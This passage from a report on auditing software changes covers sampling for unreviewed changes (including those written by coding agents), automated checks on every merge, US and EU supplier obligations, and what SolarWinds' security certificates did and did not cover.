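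When an auditor samples only a small part of a company's changes, the chance of missing those that skipped review hardly depends on the total number of changes, but the harm grows with that total. Suppose 5% of changes skip review. A company that makes 2,000 changes a year has 100 unreviewed ones, and if agents raise the total to 20,000, it has 1,000. In both cases, a sample of 25 misses all of them about 28% of the time. An auditor who keeps the old sample size therefore gives the same assurance about the rate, while ten times as many unreviewed changes go live.

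An auditor is much more likely to find the problem by sampling from the group of changes where it is concentrated. Suppose that agents wrote 400 of the 2,000 changes, including all 100 unreviewed ones. One in four agent changes then lacks a review. If the auditor draws all 25 items from the agents' changes, the chance of missing the problem falls from 28% to less than 0.1%. The auditor can only do this if the company recorded which changes agents wrote, so good labels make audits more effective as well as investigations.

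When software can apply the rule, checking every change is better still. A short program can check all 20,000 merges and list any that had no approval or were approved by one of their own authors. If it runs every day, the team can deal with each case promptly instead of hearing about it from the auditor months later. The auditor can test the program by planting a few violations and checking whether it finds them.

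The list of merges must also be complete. Someone may have put code into production without going through the repository, and even a full check of merges would miss it. The auditor should therefore start from the versions that ran in production and trace each one back to a merge.

A full check can establish whether an approval exists, but not whether the review was any good. To judge the review, someone has to read the change, the comments and the test results, which takes too long to do for 20,000 changes. It is sensible to have software check every approval and an auditor examine a small sample of high-tier changes in depth.

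### Outside duties

Governments also require some suppliers to make statements about their software. After the 2020 SolarWinds attack, the US government created a standard declaration form for its suppliers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified*. Under the rule behind the form, a company had to declare that it followed certain practices in the SSDF before a federal agency could use its software, according to *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach*.

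The White House budget office withdrew this requirement on 23 January 2026. The withdrawal memorandum, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), argues that the old policy put compliance ahead of "genuine security investments" and neglected hardware. Each agency now sets its own requirements according to risk. Agencies may still use the form, and their contracts may require suppliers to provide an SBOM on request. For a cloud service, that SBOM should describe the live production environment, so it would not normally include the coding agents that helped write the software.

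Vought's criticism has some merit. Suppliers attested to their own practices, and the SSDF leaves so much for them to define that two companies with very different review practices could both sign the form truthfully. But suppliers knew what every agency would ask, and now each agency may send a different questionnaire. A company that sells to the government should check its existing contracts before it discards the form.

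The EU has moved in the opposite direction. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Reports of severe security incidents that affect a product have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month. The duty covers products already on the market. Most of the Act's other requirements, including an SBOM in the product's technical documentation, apply from 11 December 2027.

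The Act makes no exception for AI-written code. A manufacturer whose developers can't explain a faulty component may struggle to describe the flaw within three days or identify which other products contain it. Session records and SBOMs would speed up both tasks. An online shop that only runs a website would probably fall outside the Act, but a company that sells the shop's software for others to install would be covered.

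### Whether SolarWinds had valid certificates

SolarWinds held valid security certifications while attackers controlled the system that built its Orion software. People often cite this as proof that audits don't work, but the certificates covered less than that argument implies.

SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that the attackers had access to its software development environment and internal systems at least nine months before a test run in October 2019, so by about January 2019. On 8 February, Spain's National Cryptologic Centre (2019) certified Orion Suite for Federal Government, version 3.0, under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. In July 2020, months before the attack became public, SolarWinds was still advertising certificates for earlier versions of Orion, along with several US government approvals.

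The Spanish certificate applies only to one version in the configuration that the laboratory evaluated, at a fairly low assurance level (EAL2), and the document disclaims any warranty. The certificate gave no assurance about the updates that SolarWinds built and shipped in 2020, which contained the backdoor.

The company's other known credentials were for different products. An undated SolarWinds announcement says its Database Performance Monitor passed a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, which it calls a certification. In a forum thread, *Is SolarWinds ISO 27001 compliant*, the only certificate mentioned is for a backup product. There is no sign that a SOC 2 or ISO 27001 auditor examined and approved the Orion build system. The case therefore gives little support to the idea that auditors overlook compromised build systems, but much more to the idea that customers assume a certificate covers the whole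 company.

The company's own assessments were much less flattering, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which sued it for misleading investors. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) cites a 2019 exercise in which an employee compared the company's practices with 325 controls from SP 800-53. The employee found a programme or practice in place for 21 controls and none for 198, while the other 106 needed a closer look. A 2018 internal review gave all three business units 1 out of 5 for managing access by least privilege and separation of duties. Meanwhile, the company's website carried a "Security Statement" that described good practices, which an employee who saw a draft had called "aspirational".

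These allegations never went to trial. The SEC dropped the case for good in November 2025, and the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the decision as an exercise of its discretion. The 2019 exercise also assessed whether certain products could qualify for a federal cloud programme, so 21 out of 325 is not a score for the whole company, although many of the controls covered company-wide practices. Even so, managers could learn more about the company's weaknesses from the internal lists than a customer could from any of the certificates.

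SolarWinds found that the attackers inserted the malicious code during the automated build, after any review had taken place, and never modified its source code repository. Even with better evidence of code review, an auditor could have checked every change for proper approval and found nothing wrong. To cover this risk, an audit has to include the build system, and the company needs a control that checks whether the build's output matches its source code. For example, the company can build the same source on a second, separate system and investigate any difference.
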